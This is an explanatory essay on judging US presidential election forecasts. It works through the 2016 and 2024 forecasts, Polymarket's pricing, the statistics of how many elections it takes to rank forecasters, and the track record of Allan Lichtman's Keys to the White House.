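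Wang (2016), in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?*, explained the Princeton method two days before the vote. As in 2024, Wang began with the shift in the state polls that would produce an electoral tie, which was 2.2 points by election morning. The last step was to guess how far the polls as a whole might be off, using a fat-tailed curve (a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom). Applying that curve to a lead of 2.2 points shows how much depended on the guess:

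| Assumed error on the margin | Clinton's chance | Trump's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 99 percent | 1 percent |
| 1.1 points | 93 percent | 7 percent |
| 2 points | 82 percent | 18 percent |
| 4 points | 69 percent | 31 percent |

Wang had assumed an error of less than one point because, by Wang's count, the shared error had averaged 0.6 points over six presidential elections. FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty corresponded to about four points, Wang wrote for the Princeton Election Consortium in December 2016. Before the vote, Wang had seen no precedent for a 5-point miss across the states against the front-runner. Linzer's averages at the time had Clinton 5 points ahead in Wisconsin, but Trump won the state by 47.2 percent to 46.5, according to Literary Hub's *How pollsters got the 2016 election so wrong*. Wang later called the assumption of such a small error a mistake, writing on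 the Princeton Election Consortium site that it hadn't seemed critical when the model was set up in spring 2016.

HuffPost's model used only polls. It had Clinton ahead by 6.2 points in Wisconsin, 6.7 in Michigan and 4.5 in Pennsylvania, and its 95 percent ranges excluded a Trump win in each state, but he won all three. Apart from national trends, the model gave him less than a 1 percent chance in each, and if those chances had been independent, his chance of winning all three would have been one in three million. HuffPost's overall figure of 2 percent therefore included some allowance for shared error, but far too little. In a post-mortem for HuffPost, Natalie Jackson wrote that the polls' consistency in showing Clinton ahead in the states she needed had seemed a good reason to trust them, but polls that share an error will also agree with each other.

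Gelman made a similar mistake when updating a forecast with early-voting figures. The update treated the errors in different states' figures as unrelated, which Gelman (2016) blamed for probabilities that were too close to 100 percent.

A larger assumed error may not fully explain why FiveThirtyEight gave Clinton a lower chance. Irizarry (2016), in *Not all forecasters got it wrong*, noticed that the site's adjustments to the polls had moved them about 1.5 points towards Trump on average, and that its state estimates were better for him than The New York Times's. If the error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 points, a lead of 2.2 points gives Clinton a 71 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 3.7 points gives her 82 percent. So a 1.5-point difference in the expected vote could explain much of the gap between FiveThirtyEight's 71 percent and the Times's 85 percent.

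### What the 2016 ratios are worth

FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 30 percent chance of winning and the Times gave him 15 percent, so his win favours FiveThirtyEight's forecast by 2 to 1. A reader who had trusted the two equally should then have had about 67 percent confidence in FiveThirtyEight. That is a real change, but too small to justify choosing a forecaster for the next decade. The Times had little reason to be embarrassed that a candidate it gave a 15 percent chance won. In *Why forecast an election that's too close to call?*, Gelman called the comparison "just one roll of the dice".

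If one forecast gave the winner a 30 percent chance and another gave the loser 99 percent, the result favours the first forecast by 30 to 1. A reader who began at even odds ends up 97 percent sure of the more cautious forecast. Even a reader who had thought the 99 percent forecast nine times as likely to be right should now favour the cautious one by more than 3 to 1. Gelman agrees that past results can rule out forecasts as overconfident as the 99 percent one.

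FiveThirtyEight's 30 to 1 advantage is against the number Wang displayed. Two days before the vote, Wang accepted that an error of 1.1 points was more reasonable but refused to change the calculation so late. *Final Projections 2016* (Wang, 2016) gave the resulting 93 percent in the text, and against that figure FiveThirtyEight's advantage is about 4 to 1. The displayed number is the fair one to score, because most readers saw it and forecasters shouldn't get to pick a better one afterwards. But someone deciding whether to trust Wang's general approach, with the error corrected, should use the smaller ratio. In Princeton Election Consortium's *Looking ahead*, Wang acknowledged that the polls had failed and that the forecast had amplified their failure.

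If Clinton had won, the result would have favoured the 99 percent forecast over FiveThirtyEight's, but only by 1.4 to 1. So even if FiveThirtyEight's 71 percent was exactly right, there was a 71 percent chance that the result would slightly favour the other forecast and a 29 percent chance that it would strongly favour FiveThirtyEight's. According to The Conversation's *US election final results*, Clinton would have won by 307 to 231 if she had held the few closest states that she lost. That was also Wang's median forecast. After such a win, many readers would have concluded, on evidence of only 1.4 to 1, that Silver had been needlessly timid.

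Nautilus' *The devil in the polling data* criticises the 71 percent because small changes in the assumed error can greatly change a win probability, an objection Jackson also raised against win probabilities in general. The table of Wang's assumptions supports this objection, but the objection applies at least as strongly to the forecasters who published 98 and 99 percent.

### When a close result supports the cautious forecaster

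After a close election, forecasters who stressed uncertainty often claim vindication, or others claim it for them. Irizarry wrote the day after the 2016 vote that Silver had "once again, got it right". Jackson, who had argued with Silver on Twitter during the last week, conceded that Silver "was right to sound the alarm". The reasoning has three parts, each of which needs checking: the forecaster warned that the polls could be well off, the result was close, and a close result is what one should expect when polls are unreliable.

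A forecaster can give a cautious-looking win probability without assuming a large error. An expected lead of 3 points with a standard deviation of 3 gives the same 84 percent chance of winning as a lead of 1 point with a standard deviation of 1. If the candidate wins by half a point, that margin favours the second forecast by almost 4 to 1, although the second forecaster trusted the polls more. Comparing forecasters' views of uncertainty requires holding the expected lead fixed.

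Suppose two forecasters both expect the favourite to lead by 3 points. One uses a standard deviation of 3 points and gives the favourite an 84 percent chance of winning, while the other is more confident, using 1 point and giving 99.9 percent. The favourite wins by half a point. A score based only on who won slightly favours the confident forecaster, who gave the winner about 1.2 times the probability that the other did.

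The margin reverses this. For a margin, the likelihood ratio compares the heights of the two forecast curves at the actual result. If both curves are bell curves with the same centre, and the result misses that centre by d points, the ratio in favour of the forecaster with the larger standard deviation is

(s ÷ S) × exp[(d² ÷ 2) × (1/s² − 1/S²)]

where S is the larger standard deviation and s the smaller. Here the miss is 2.5 points, and the ratio is 5.4 to 1 in favour of the uncertain forecaster. For the confident forecaster, the result was two and a half standard deviations away, which should rarely happen. The next table gives the ratios for other results.

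| Expected lead | Favourite's result | Ratio from the winner alone | Ratio from the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | Wins by 3 | 1.2 to 1 for the confident forecaster | 3 to 1 for the confident forecaster |
| 3 points | Wins by 0.5 | 1.2 to 1 for the confident forecaster | 5.4 to 1 for the uncertain forecaster |
| 3 points | Wins by 5.5 | 1.2 to 1 for the confident forecaster | 5.4 to 1 for the uncertain forecaster |
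| 3 points | Loses by 0.8 | 118 to 1 for the uncertain forecaster | 204 to 1 for the uncertain forecaster |
| Tie | Either side wins by 0.5 | Even | 2.7 to 1 for the confident forecaster |

A 5.5-point win supports the uncertain forecaster exactly as much as a 0.5-point win does, because both results are 2.5 points away from the 3-point win that both forecasters expected. With these standard deviations, a miss of more than about 1.6 points favours the uncertain forecaster, and a smaller miss favours the confident one. The winning margin matters only because it determines the size of the miss.

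This is why the argument fails when forecasters expected a near-tie, as most did in 2024. If both forecasters expected a tie and the winner's margin was half a point, the polls were very accurate. The result then favours the forecaster who trusted them and counts against one who spent the campaign warning of enormous polling errors, however close the race felt on election night.

A close result can support the less confident forecast when forecasters agreed on a clear lead and the favourite fell well short of it, as in 2016. A shift of just under a point in every state would have made Clinton president, so Wang's estimate of a 2.2-point lead for her was about 3 points too high. Using that estimate and Wang's fat-tailed curve, the miss favours an assumed error of 4 points over one of 0.5 by about 15 to 1, and over the revised 1.1 by about 2.4 to 1. These ratios are lower than the roughly 28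 to 1 and 4 to 1 given by the winner alone, because fat tails make a large miss less improbable when the assumed error is small.

Even then, the result doesn't show that the cautious forecaster was cautious by the right amount. Take the half-point win again, with an expected lead of 3 points. A standard deviation of 3 points gives the favourite an 84 percent chance, and one of 2 points gives 93 percent, but the result is only 1.03 times as likely under the first as under the second, which is almost no evidence. A third forecaster with a standard deviation of 6 points would have said 69 percent, and the result is only 1.5 times as likely under 3 points as under 6. So one narrow election can discredit a forecaster who said 99.9 percent, but not those who said 69, 84 or 93 percent.

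Irizarry also cited the margins in 16 competitive states, 15 of which fell within FiveThirtyEight's ranges. That would be ideal for 95 percent ranges, but a reader pointed out that FiveThirtyEight published 80 percent ranges, which should have missed about three of the 16. If anything, the ranges were too wide, although states that share a polling error provide much less evidence than 16 separate tests would.

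### Could someone have known?

Beating an overconfident rival is a fairly low standard for a forecast. A forecaster who was confident that Trump would win narrowly in 2016 would have beaten FiveThirtyEight as well. Someone with better information may be able to predict the winner even when a race ends within a point, so a narrow result doesn't prove that a forecast near 50 percent was the best possible.

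Some information in 2016 pointed towards Trump. In May, before polls had much influence on the model, Linzer's fundamentals gave Clinton only a 35 percent chance. The polls raised it to 65 percent by July and to 96 percent after the first debate. Anyone who had stuck with the May figure would have given Trump's win 2.3 times the probability that FiveThirtyEight's final forecast gave it. But the people with the best private data didn't seem to know more. Linzer reports that on the eve of the election, the Trump campaign's own analysts gave Trump a 30 percent chance at best.

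In 2024 a French trader who called himself Théo bet heavily on Trump on the exchange Polymarket, using polls that nobody else had seen. Nocera's *How a French Whale Made $85 Million off Trump's Win* reports that he approached the polling firm YouGov on October 15, three weeks before the vote. Théo believed that some Trump supporters were hiding their views from pollsters, so he wanted to ask people in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin how they thought their neighbours would vote. By then he had bet $30 million. When he saw the answers, he sold nearly everything he could and raised his stake to $80 million. The analysis firm Chainalysis estimated his profit at close to $79 million, The Block reported.

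Théo told Nocera that the neighbour results matched Polymarket's prices, which gave Trump a 55 to 60 percent chance in each of the three states. According to Grey Swan Fraternity's repost of the article, he then reasoned that if Trump had a 60 percent chance in each state, Harris was very unlikely to win all three. That is true if the states are independent, because her chance is then 0.4³, or about 6 percent. But if the polls in all three states miss by the same amount, her chance is still 40 percent. Théo also seems to have confused a share of survey answers with a chance of winning, a mistake researchers have found among ordinary readers of forecasts.

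The strongest evidence against the neighbour method comes from YouGov, the firm that ran the polls. It compared the method with a standard poll in the three states and North Carolina. The neighbour method picked the winner in all four states, and the standard poll in only two. But the neighbour method exaggerated Trump's support so much that all four results fell outside its ranges, while all four fell inside the standard poll's. The neighbour method therefore did better on winners but worse on margins, and YouGov concluded that it had picked the right winners by luck.

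Asking people how their neighbours are voting can also favour Republicans because Democrats are concentrated in cities. *Seven lessons I didn't learn from Election Day* (2024) describes a hypothetical tied state where a quarter of the voters live in a city that backs Harris by 80 to 20, and the rest live in rural areas that back Trump by 60 to 40. If everyone correctly reports how most of their neighbours are voting, 75 percent will say Trump. The effect in Pennsylvania should be smaller, since Trump won 51 percent of the two-party vote and 55 percent of residents live in counties that he carried. In 2022, a Marist poll that asked about friends, family and colleagues gave the Republicans a 16-point lead, while the ordinary question correctly gave them a 3-point lead.

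Théo was still right that the public polls underestimated Trump. *Polling by asking people about their neighbors* (2024), a post on Gelman's blog, quotes a reader who wondered whether pollsters were ignoring a method that would improve their results or had good reasons not to use it. YouGov's figures suggest that they had good reasons, at least for Théo's version of the question, though other versions may do better. Théo got the idea from academic work on asking people about their social circles, a method that had performed well in some earlier polls.

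### Polymarket's 60 percent

Polymarket, the exchange where Théo placed his bets, gave Trump about a 60 percent chance just before the election, while Silver and several forecasting sites had the race about even. Trump won, and many people credited the market. Two years later, KSL's *Inside the booming market for US midterm election bets* still described 2024 as the year prediction markets went against the polls and signalled his victory.

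Soon after the vote, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* that the result was almost worthless as evidence. Polymarket had given Trump a 60 percent chance and the forecasting site Metaculus had given him 50 percent, so his win favored Polymarket by a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. Alexander had been 90 percent sure that Metaculus was more accurate, and after Trump's win he was 88 percent sure. Someone who had trusted the two equally should have become about 55 percent sure that Polymarket was more accurate.

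A single election result can favour one forecast over a 50 percent forecast by at most 2 to 1, because the highest probability a forecast can give the winner is 100 percent. So even if Théo had been certain that Trump would win, the outcome alone couldn't have shown that the race was predictable.

Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets for the Win* (2024) treated Trump's win as showing that Théo had moved the market "towards accuracy". That is true if accuracy means putting a higher probability on what happened. But if Trump's chance really was 50 percent, given everything anyone could have known, then a price of 60 was too high even though he won. The outcome alone can't show whether it was.

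The better replies concern what Alexander believed before the election. He preferred Metaculus partly because forecasters who didn't bet money had beaten the real-money markets in 2022, and partly because such markets sometimes keep absurd prices for weeks. After Harris had lost, PredictIt's price still implied a 7 percent chance that she would be the next president. But his main reason was that Théo's buying had raised Trump's price on Polymarket, and he saw no reason for Trump's real chance to depend on how one Frenchman spent his money. Until early October, Trump's chance had been about 4 points higher on Polymarket than on Metaculus. At the height of Théo's buying, the gap was 13 points. Alexander estimated that the price would have been about 54 percent without Théo. It might have reached 90 if Théo had been ten times richer, or been 56 if he had bought a yacht.

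Bayesian Investor (2024), a blog by a trader, accepted Alexander's arithmetic but replied that a market price also reflects everyone who could have bet against Théo and chose not to. The blog's author could have bet a five- or six-figure sum against Trump through Interactive Brokers, but saw little reason to think that Théo was more biased than the people forecasting 50 percent. Interactive Brokers reported handling $560 million of election contracts, and Kalshi a little under $400 million, so there was enough money to offset most of Théo's.

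Alexander had anticipated this. Under the Kelly criterion, a formula for making money grow as fast as possible over many bets, someone with $1 million who believes the race is even should bet about $166,000 on Harris when Trump's price is 60 cents. Hardly anyone would risk that much on one election. If each opponent bet $2,000, it would take 15,000 to 35,000 of them to balance Théo's bets. Americans could reach Polymarket only by disguising their location and buying cryptocurrency.

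Prices on the other exchanges complicate Alexander's account. He thought they had risen because traders were buying Trump contracts wherever they were cheaper and selling them on Polymarket. If this trading linked the prices closely, Théo had to outweigh the money on all the exchanges. If the link was weak, the high prices elsewhere partly reflected other people's opinions. Clinton and Huang's *Prediction Markets?* studied more than 2,500 contracts on four exchanges in the last five weeks of the campaign. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* reports their finding that prices for the presidential race differed between the exchanges and did not always move together. The link was therefore imperfect, which gives Bayesian Investor's reply some support but also counts against the idea that the markets combined all the available information efficiently.

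Théo also did not control the price. According to Fortune (2024), Trump's odds on Polymarket fell from 65 percent on October 27 to 56 percent on November 3, the day after a respected pollster showed Harris ahead in Iowa. Trump won Iowa by 13 points. Théo's stubbornness looks better here than the crowd's reaction, but again only because we know the result.

Cutting, Hughes-Berheim and colleagues (2025), in *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?*, conclude that Polymarket was superior to polling in 2024, particularly in the swing states. But they compare the market's chances of winning with the polls' levels of support, which are different quantities. The swing states also add less evidence than they seem to. Suppose the market had given Trump a 60 percent chance in each of the seven and a rival forecast had given him 50 percent. If the states were independent,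 his sweep would favour the market by 1.2⁷, or 3.6 to 1. If the same polling error decided all seven, it would favour the market by only 1.2 to 1.

In *Political prediction and the wisdom of crowds* (2025), Sethi, Seager and colleagues used a more careful test. They imagined a trader who believed a model's forecasts and bet on Polymarket whenever the price differed, and they calculated the trader's profit. They tested models from FiveThirtyEight, The Economist and Silver Bulletin from early August to election day. No model beat the market on the presidency, but some did so convincingly in less visible races. Three months of daily prices make the presidential comparison look larger than it is, because a single result settled all those bets.

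## How many elections it takes to rank forecasters

Trump's win in 2016 favoured FiveThirtyEight's forecast over The New York Times's by about 2 to 1, too little to settle which forecaster is better. More elections would help, but Americans choose a president only once every four years. In an August 2024 working paper, *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood calculated that it takes decades to show that a good forecaster beats someone guessing at random, and can take millennia to rank good forecasters against each other.

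### Beating a coin-flipper

Grimmer and colleagues begin with a pundit who picks the winner of each presidential election by flipping a coin and a forecaster who has a fixed chance of picking correctly. They assume that the two pick independently and that elections are independent of each other, so that every election provides as much information as possible. They then ask how many elections it takes for the forecaster to have a 95 percent chance of calling more winners than the pundit.

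| Forecaster's chance of picking the winner | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 6 | 24 |
| 85 percent | 12 | 48 |
| 75 percent | 24 | 96 |
| 65 percent | 65 | 260 |
| 55 percent | 559 | 2,236 |

The 75 percent row matches FiveThirtyEight's record from 2008 to 2020, when the site's favourite won three elections out of four. After one election, a forecaster this good has a 37.5 percent chance of being ahead of the pundit, a 12.5 percent chance of being behind, and a 50 percent chance of being level. After four elections, the chance of being ahead is still only 66 percent.

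As a forecaster's advantage over a coin flip shrinks, the number of elections needed to show it grows much faster. A forecaster who is right 55 percent of the time has a fifth of the advantage of one who is right 75 percent of the time, and needs more than twenty times as many elections to show it.

### Telling 89 percent from 85 percent

Counting correct calls ignores the probabilities, so Grimmer and colleagues also compared forecasters on the Brier score. They imagined a series of elections in which the favourite always has an 89 percent chance of winning, the figure that FiveThirtyEight gave Joe Biden in 2020. If one forecaster always says 89 percent and another always says 85, it takes 647 elections, or 2,588 years, for the first to have a 95 percent chance of having the better score.

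The figure seems absurd for a gap of 4 points, but it follows from a short calculation. If favourites have won a fraction f of the elections so far, a forecaster who always says q has an average Brier score of

(q − f)² + f(1 − f)

The second term is the same for both forecasters, so the one whose q is closer to f has the better score. The midpoint between 85 and 89 is 87, so the better forecaster leads only when favourites have won more than 87 percent of the time.

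In the long run they will win 89 percent of the time, but over a short run the proportion varies a lot. Its standard deviation after T elections is √(0.89 × 0.11 ÷ T), which is about 6 points after 25 elections. At that stage, a proportion of 84 percent would be unremarkable, and it would put the worse forecaster ahead. For a 95 percent chance that the proportion is above 87, the 2-point distance from 89 to 87 has to be about 1.645 standard deviations. More generally, if the true chance is p,

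elections needed ≈ 10.8 × p(1 − p) ÷ (gap between the forecasts)²

When p is 0.89 and the gap is 0.04, the formula gives about 660 elections, close to the exact count of 647. The next table applies the formula to other pairs.

| True chance, which one forecaster states | Rival's forecast | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 percent | 85 percent | about 650 | about 2,600 |
| 50 percent | 46 percent | about 1,700 | about 6,800 |
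| 50 percent | 60 percent | about 270 | about 1,100 |
| 71 percent | 85 percent | about 120 | about 480 |

Win probabilities are hardest to compare in toss-ups, because the variance of the outcome, p(1 − p), is largest at 50 percent. A 4-point gap between forecasts takes 650 elections to detect at 89 percent and about 1,700 when the race is even. In 2024 Split Ticket gave Harris a 53 percent chance and The Economist gave her 56, and learning which site was better at setting such probabilities would take more elections than anyone alive will see. The last row uses the chances that FiveThirtyEight and The New York Times gave Clinton in 2016. Even if FiveThirtyEight's figure was exactly right, the same contest would have to recur for almost five centuries before the site could be expected to reliably have the better Brier score.

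Grimmer and colleagues report the same waiting times for absolute error, the improper measure that rewards exaggeration, as for the Brier score. They justify this in their appendix by saying that squaring preserves the order of the errors. That is true for a single forecast, but not for an average over many. On absolute error, the forecaster who says 89 beats the one who says 85 as soon as favourites have won more than half the time, and there is a 97 percent chance of that after three elections. The mistake doesn't affect the Brier score calculations, so the figure of 2,588 years still holds.

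### Fifty-one contests on one night

A presidential election also produces a result in every state and the District of Columbia, so it might seem to offer 51 tests instead of one. The trouble is that a forecaster who is wrong in Wisconsin is likely to be wrong in Michigan too. Grimmer and colleagues measure how much this matters with a simplified model in which a forecaster has the same chance of being right in every state, and the correlation between being right in one state and being right in another is always ρ. After T elections in N states, the variance of the forecaster's observed success rate is

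σ²(1 − ρ) ÷ (N × T) + σ²ρ ÷ T

Here σ² is the variance for a single state. Adding states shrinks the first term but not the second, which only more elections can reduce.

For a single election, the two terms add up to σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N. If the races were independent, n of them would give a variance of σ² ÷ n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of races, the number of independent races that would carry as much information as the correlated ones:

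Effective number of races = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

| Correlation | 7 swing states | 51 state contests | 3,000 counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 51 | 3,000 |
| 0.05 | 5.4 | 14.6 | 19.9 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number of races can't exceed 1 ÷ ρ, however many races are held. If ρ is 0.2, a set of 51 contests provides less than five races' worth of evidence about a forecaster, and replacing states with thousands of counties barely helps. The gain from counties is probably smaller than the table shows, because neighbouring counties share more of their errors than states do. The same formula works for comparing two forecasters, but ρ is then the correlation across states of the difference between the two forecasters' scores.

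Real states provide less information than this simplified model implies. Almost every forecaster calls Wyoming correctly, so Wyoming does little to distinguish them. Some states also matter more to the final result than others. A forecaster who is slightly more accurate in many small states but badly wrong about Pennsylvania can have the better average score across 51 contests and still be worse at predicting who wins the presidency.

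Grimmer and colleagues ran a more realistic simulation to test how much state results help in practice. They treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and drew sequences of 1,000 election maps from it, including its correlations between states. One forecaster, the "oracle", knew the model's probabilities. Its rivals were The Economist's 2020 forecast, PredictIt prices, political scientist Rachel Bitecofer's forecast The Cycle, and FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast. The table shows how many elections it took for the oracle's record to be reliably better than each rival's.

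| Rival | Brier score by state | Correct calls by state | Electoral votes, squared error | Electoral votes, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight 2016 | 14 | 27 | 29 | 39 |
| The Cycle | 17 | 55 | 529 | 653 |
| The Economist | 21 | 317 | 302 | over 1,000 |
| PredictIt | 22 | 23 | 33 | 44 |

The choice of FiveThirtyEight as the oracle was arbitrary, so these numbers don't rank the real forecasts. They do show that scoring probabilities state by state is by far the quickest of the four methods. Even with this method, it would take 56 years to detect a forecaster who reused the 2016 forecast for every later election.

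The last column may overstate how many elections are needed. The oracle predicted the mean number of electoral votes, but the median minimises absolute error, so a rival whose prediction was nearer the median could keep beating the oracle however many elections were held. The simulation is otherwise too optimistic, because it repeats the 2020 election every time, with the same polls and the same economy.

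Forecasters also change their methods between elections, and sometimes during one. According to *Introduction to Forecasting the 2024 US Elections*, Biden withdrew from the race four days after academic forecasters had submitted their articles for a journal's special issue. They had built their models for a sitting president seeking a second term, and the editors let them revise. A track record that runs through 2024 may therefore cover more than one version of a forecaster's method.

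### Fundamentals against polls

Even if individual forecasters can't be ranked, it might be possible to rank kinds of forecast. Silver argued in 2012 that models based on fundamentals had failed at predicting presidential elections. Grimmer and colleagues updated the comparison by averaging each year's published fundamentals forecasts and setting the average beside the last forecasts from three poll-based sites. The figures below are absolute errors, in percentage points of the two-party vote.

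| Year | Fundamentals, average | FiveThirtyEight | Princeton Election Consortium | The Economist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2.07 | 0.20 | 0.30 | – |
| 2012 | 1.32 | 0.70 | 0.90 | – |
| 2016 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.90 | – |
| 2020 | 0.09 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 2.10 |

The poll-based forecasts did better than the fundamentals forecasts in the first two elections and worse in the next two. Over all four, the average error was 1.0 points for fundamentals and 0.9 for polls. Such a small gap is surprising, since the fundamentals forecasters had published weeks or months earlier and used only a handful of numbers.

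But the comparison favors the models in the first column, because their 2020 figure is an average of ten models, and errors in opposite directions cancel. A reader who had picked one of the ten in advance could have been much further off than 0.09 points. The poll-based sites did not benefit from this averaging. Four elections and a difference of 0.1 points are not enough to show that either group is better, as Grimmer and colleagues also conclude.

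### Is the standard of proof too high?

In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts*, Gelman accepts most of this but calls "decades to millennia" an overstatement. The comparison with the coin-flipping pundit is based only on who won, and a forecaster who correctly predicts a landslide has shown much more than an ability to pick the winner.

Ronald Reagan won about 60 percent of the two-party vote in 1984. Suppose one forecaster had expected him to get 58 percent, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and another had expected a tie, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If both used bell curves, Reagan's vote share would favour the first forecaster by about 10 to 1. His win alone could favour any forecaster over the second by at most 2 to 1, because the second gave him a 50 percent chance of winning.

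Grimmer and colleagues replied with the example of the political scientist Steven Rosenstone, who published a forecasting model in 1983. If the model picked the winner 85 percent of the time and Rosenstone had started in 1980, it would have taken until 2028 to distinguish the model from the coin-flipping pundit, and longer if the pundit could recognise an obvious landslide. Gelman agreed about the better-informed pundit, who can always match a forecaster by repeating the forecast. But he wrote that the important thing about Rosenstone's model was that it predicted the size of the win.

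Morris, then at FiveThirtyEight, added that a coin-flipper doesn't know that Wyoming will vote Republican and Connecticut Democratic. One election is therefore enough to distinguish a forecaster from a coin-flipper. If a forecaster gets the 44 contests outside the seven swing states right and every swing state wrong, a coin-flipper has less than one chance in 16 million of doing as well. Correlated polling errors don't improve those odds, because the coin flips are independent of one another. Morris suggested a tougher benchmark, a pundit who expects each state to vote much as it did last time, and said that losing to that pundit would be more worrying.

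Margins help much less in choosing between two serious forecasts of a close race. Suppose a candidate's true chance of winning is 50 percent. One forecaster says 50 percent, and a rival who assumes the same standard deviation says 60 because of a slightly different expected vote. The better forecaster needs about 270 elections to have a 95 percent chance of leading if they are judged by winners. Judging them by margins reduces that to about 170, which is still nearly 700 years of elections held every four years.

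In *Why forecast an election that's too close to call?*, Gelman likewise says that it could take hundreds of years to distinguish reasonable forecasts, whereas weather and sports forecasters can check their work daily. A short record can still expose extreme overconfidence. Suppose favourites really have the 71 percent chance that FiveThirtyEight gave Clinton, and one forecaster always says 71 percent while another always says 99. On the Brier score, the first forecaster needs 25 elections for a 95 percent chance of being ahead. On the logarithmic score, nine are enough, because a single upset in that time puts the first forecaster ahead.

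In *Election predictions can't be proven* (2024), the mathematician Jay Daigle accepts the arithmetic but objects to the standard. He says Grimmer is asking forecasts to pass the kind of hypothesis test that scientists use before they treat something as an established fact. People make most decisions on weaker evidence. Investors, for example, can't wait until they know which companies will succeed, because by then it is too late to invest. A reader can also look at a forecaster's record in congressional elections and criticise the model's assumptions.

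Suppose a reader lowers the standard to an 80 percent chance that the better forecaster leads. The forecaster who is right 75 percent of the time then needs nine elections instead of 24 to get ahead of the coin-flipper, which fits within a working life. But the forecaster who says 89 percent still needs about 170 elections, or nearly 700 years, to get ahead of the one who says 85. So Daigle's argument is a good reason to trust a competent forecaster over a guess, but it doesn't help a reader choose between two competent forecasters from their presidential records.

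Grimmer and colleagues would also dispute part of Daigle's alternative. They think extrapolating from sports or Congress to the presidency requires strong assumptions, because presidential elections pose their own problems. They agree that readers can reject implausible methods by examining them, but expect the remaining disagreements about assumptions to be hard to settle without election results.

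### Flawless records by luck

A long run of correct calls impresses people more than a Brier score does. According to ABC News' *How elections forecasters became political 'prophets'*, the economist Louis Bean became famous for a 1948 book suggesting that Harry Truman was the favourite, when most experts expected Truman to lose. Two years later, The Washington Post called him a "political prophet". In 1967 he predicted that Lyndon Johnson would beat Richard Nixon the following year, but Johnson dropped out and Nixon won.

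If enough people guess, at least one will almost certainly have a perfect record. The chance of calling ten coin flips in a row is 1 in 1,024, so if 1,000 people each flip a coin for ten elections, about one should get them all right. The Postrider's *Allan Lichtman is Famous for Correctly Predicting the 2016 Election* uses this example. Its two writers, who build election models themselves, also apply the argument to their own record of four elections called correctly, which a coin-flipper has about a 6 percent chance of matching.

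Guessers who read the news do much better than that. Suppose that five of the ten elections each have a clear favourite with a 90 percent chance of winning, and the other five are even. If 1,000 people pick the clear favourites and guess the rest, about 18 of them will have a perfect record.

How a reader came across the forecaster also matters. Suppose one forecaster in 1,000 has real skill and is right 90 percent of the time, while the others flip coins. The skilled forecaster has a 35 percent chance of calling ten elections in a row, and each of the others has a 1 in 1,024 chance. A perfect record therefore multiplies the odds of skill by 357, from 1:999 to about 0.36:1, which is still only a 26 percent chance. Newspapers write about the forecaster with the perfect record and ignore the other 999, so readers rarely learn how many forecasters there were.

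### What Allan Lichtman predicted

Allan Lichtman, a historian at American University, has the most famous record of this kind. In 1981 he and the seismologist Vladimir Keilis-Borok devised the "Keys to the White House", thirteen true-or-false statements about the party that holds the presidency. One is that the economy is not in recession during the campaign, and another is that the party's candidate is charismatic or a national hero. If six or more are false, Lichtman predicts that the party will lose. He has used the Keys since the 1984 election, and for years newspapers said he had never been wrong.

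Some of Lichtman's predictions were easy. According to The Postrider, Bill Clinton was 16 points ahead in the polls when Lichtman predicted his re-election in 1996. Other predictions were riskier. In 1988 he picked George H. W. Bush when Michael Dukakis had a lead of similar size. In his reply to the site, Lichtman points out that he predicted Reagan's re-election in April 1982, when Reagan's approval rating was 43 percent.

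The record of the Keys to the White House depends on whether they are supposed to predict the winner of the popular vote or of the presidency. In 2000 they favoured Al Gore, who won the popular vote but lost the presidency. In 2016 they favoured Donald Trump, who lost the popular vote but won the presidency. In 2024 they favoured Kamala Harris, who lost both.

| What counts as a correct call | 2000 | 2016 | 2024 | Total since 1984 |
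|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of the popular vote | right | wrong | wrong | 9 of 11 |
| Winner of the presidency | wrong | right | wrong | 9 of 11 |
| Popular vote until 2012, presidency from 2016 | right | right | wrong | 10 of 11 |

Before 2024, Lichtman could therefore claim ten out of ten only by changing the target between 2000 and 2016. Applying either target throughout gives nine out of ten, the count in Research Live's *US historian blames disinformation for incorrect election prediction* (2024). Lichtman says he changed the target before the 2016 vote because Democrats had begun to win millions of surplus votes in California and New York, which made the popular vote irrelevant to who would govern. He cites a Washington Post interview published on September 23, 2016, in which he said that the Keys pointed to a Trump victory, without mentioning the popular vote.

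His other writing from that autumn is hard to reconcile with this. In History News Network's *Assuming History's a Good Guide, Trump's Going to Win*, published before the election, Lichtman predicted that Trump would "win the presidency". In the same article he wrote that the Keys "predict the national popular vote", and that the winner of that vote had lost the presidency only once in 125 years. He also wrote in the October issue of *Social Education* that the Keys predict the popular vote, not the electoral vote count. Reuters' *A Trump loss would 'upset the verdict of history'* (2016) reported on October 5 that the Keys favoured Trump to win the popular vote.

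Lichtman later said that he had finished the journal article before the interview. But The Postrider's *Allan Lichtman Says He Changed What the 13 Keys Predicted for 2016* reports that the Post recorded the interview on September 21. An editor at the journal told the site that Lichtman submitted the article on September 22 and made final edits on October 3. Lichtman replied that any changes at that stage would not have been substantive, and the editor then deferred to his account. The Postrider found no source from before the election in which he announced a new target.

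*Historian's Prediction*, American University's announcement of the 2016 call, now carries a correction saying that the Keys predict the winner of the race, not the popular vote. The correction is undated, so we can't tell from it when the change took place.

These documents best support the reading that Lichtman expected Trump to win both the popular vote and the presidency, as PBS reported after the election. He was right about the presidency, when all the best-known forecasters favoured Clinton, but wrong about the popular vote, which he had said the Keys were built to predict.

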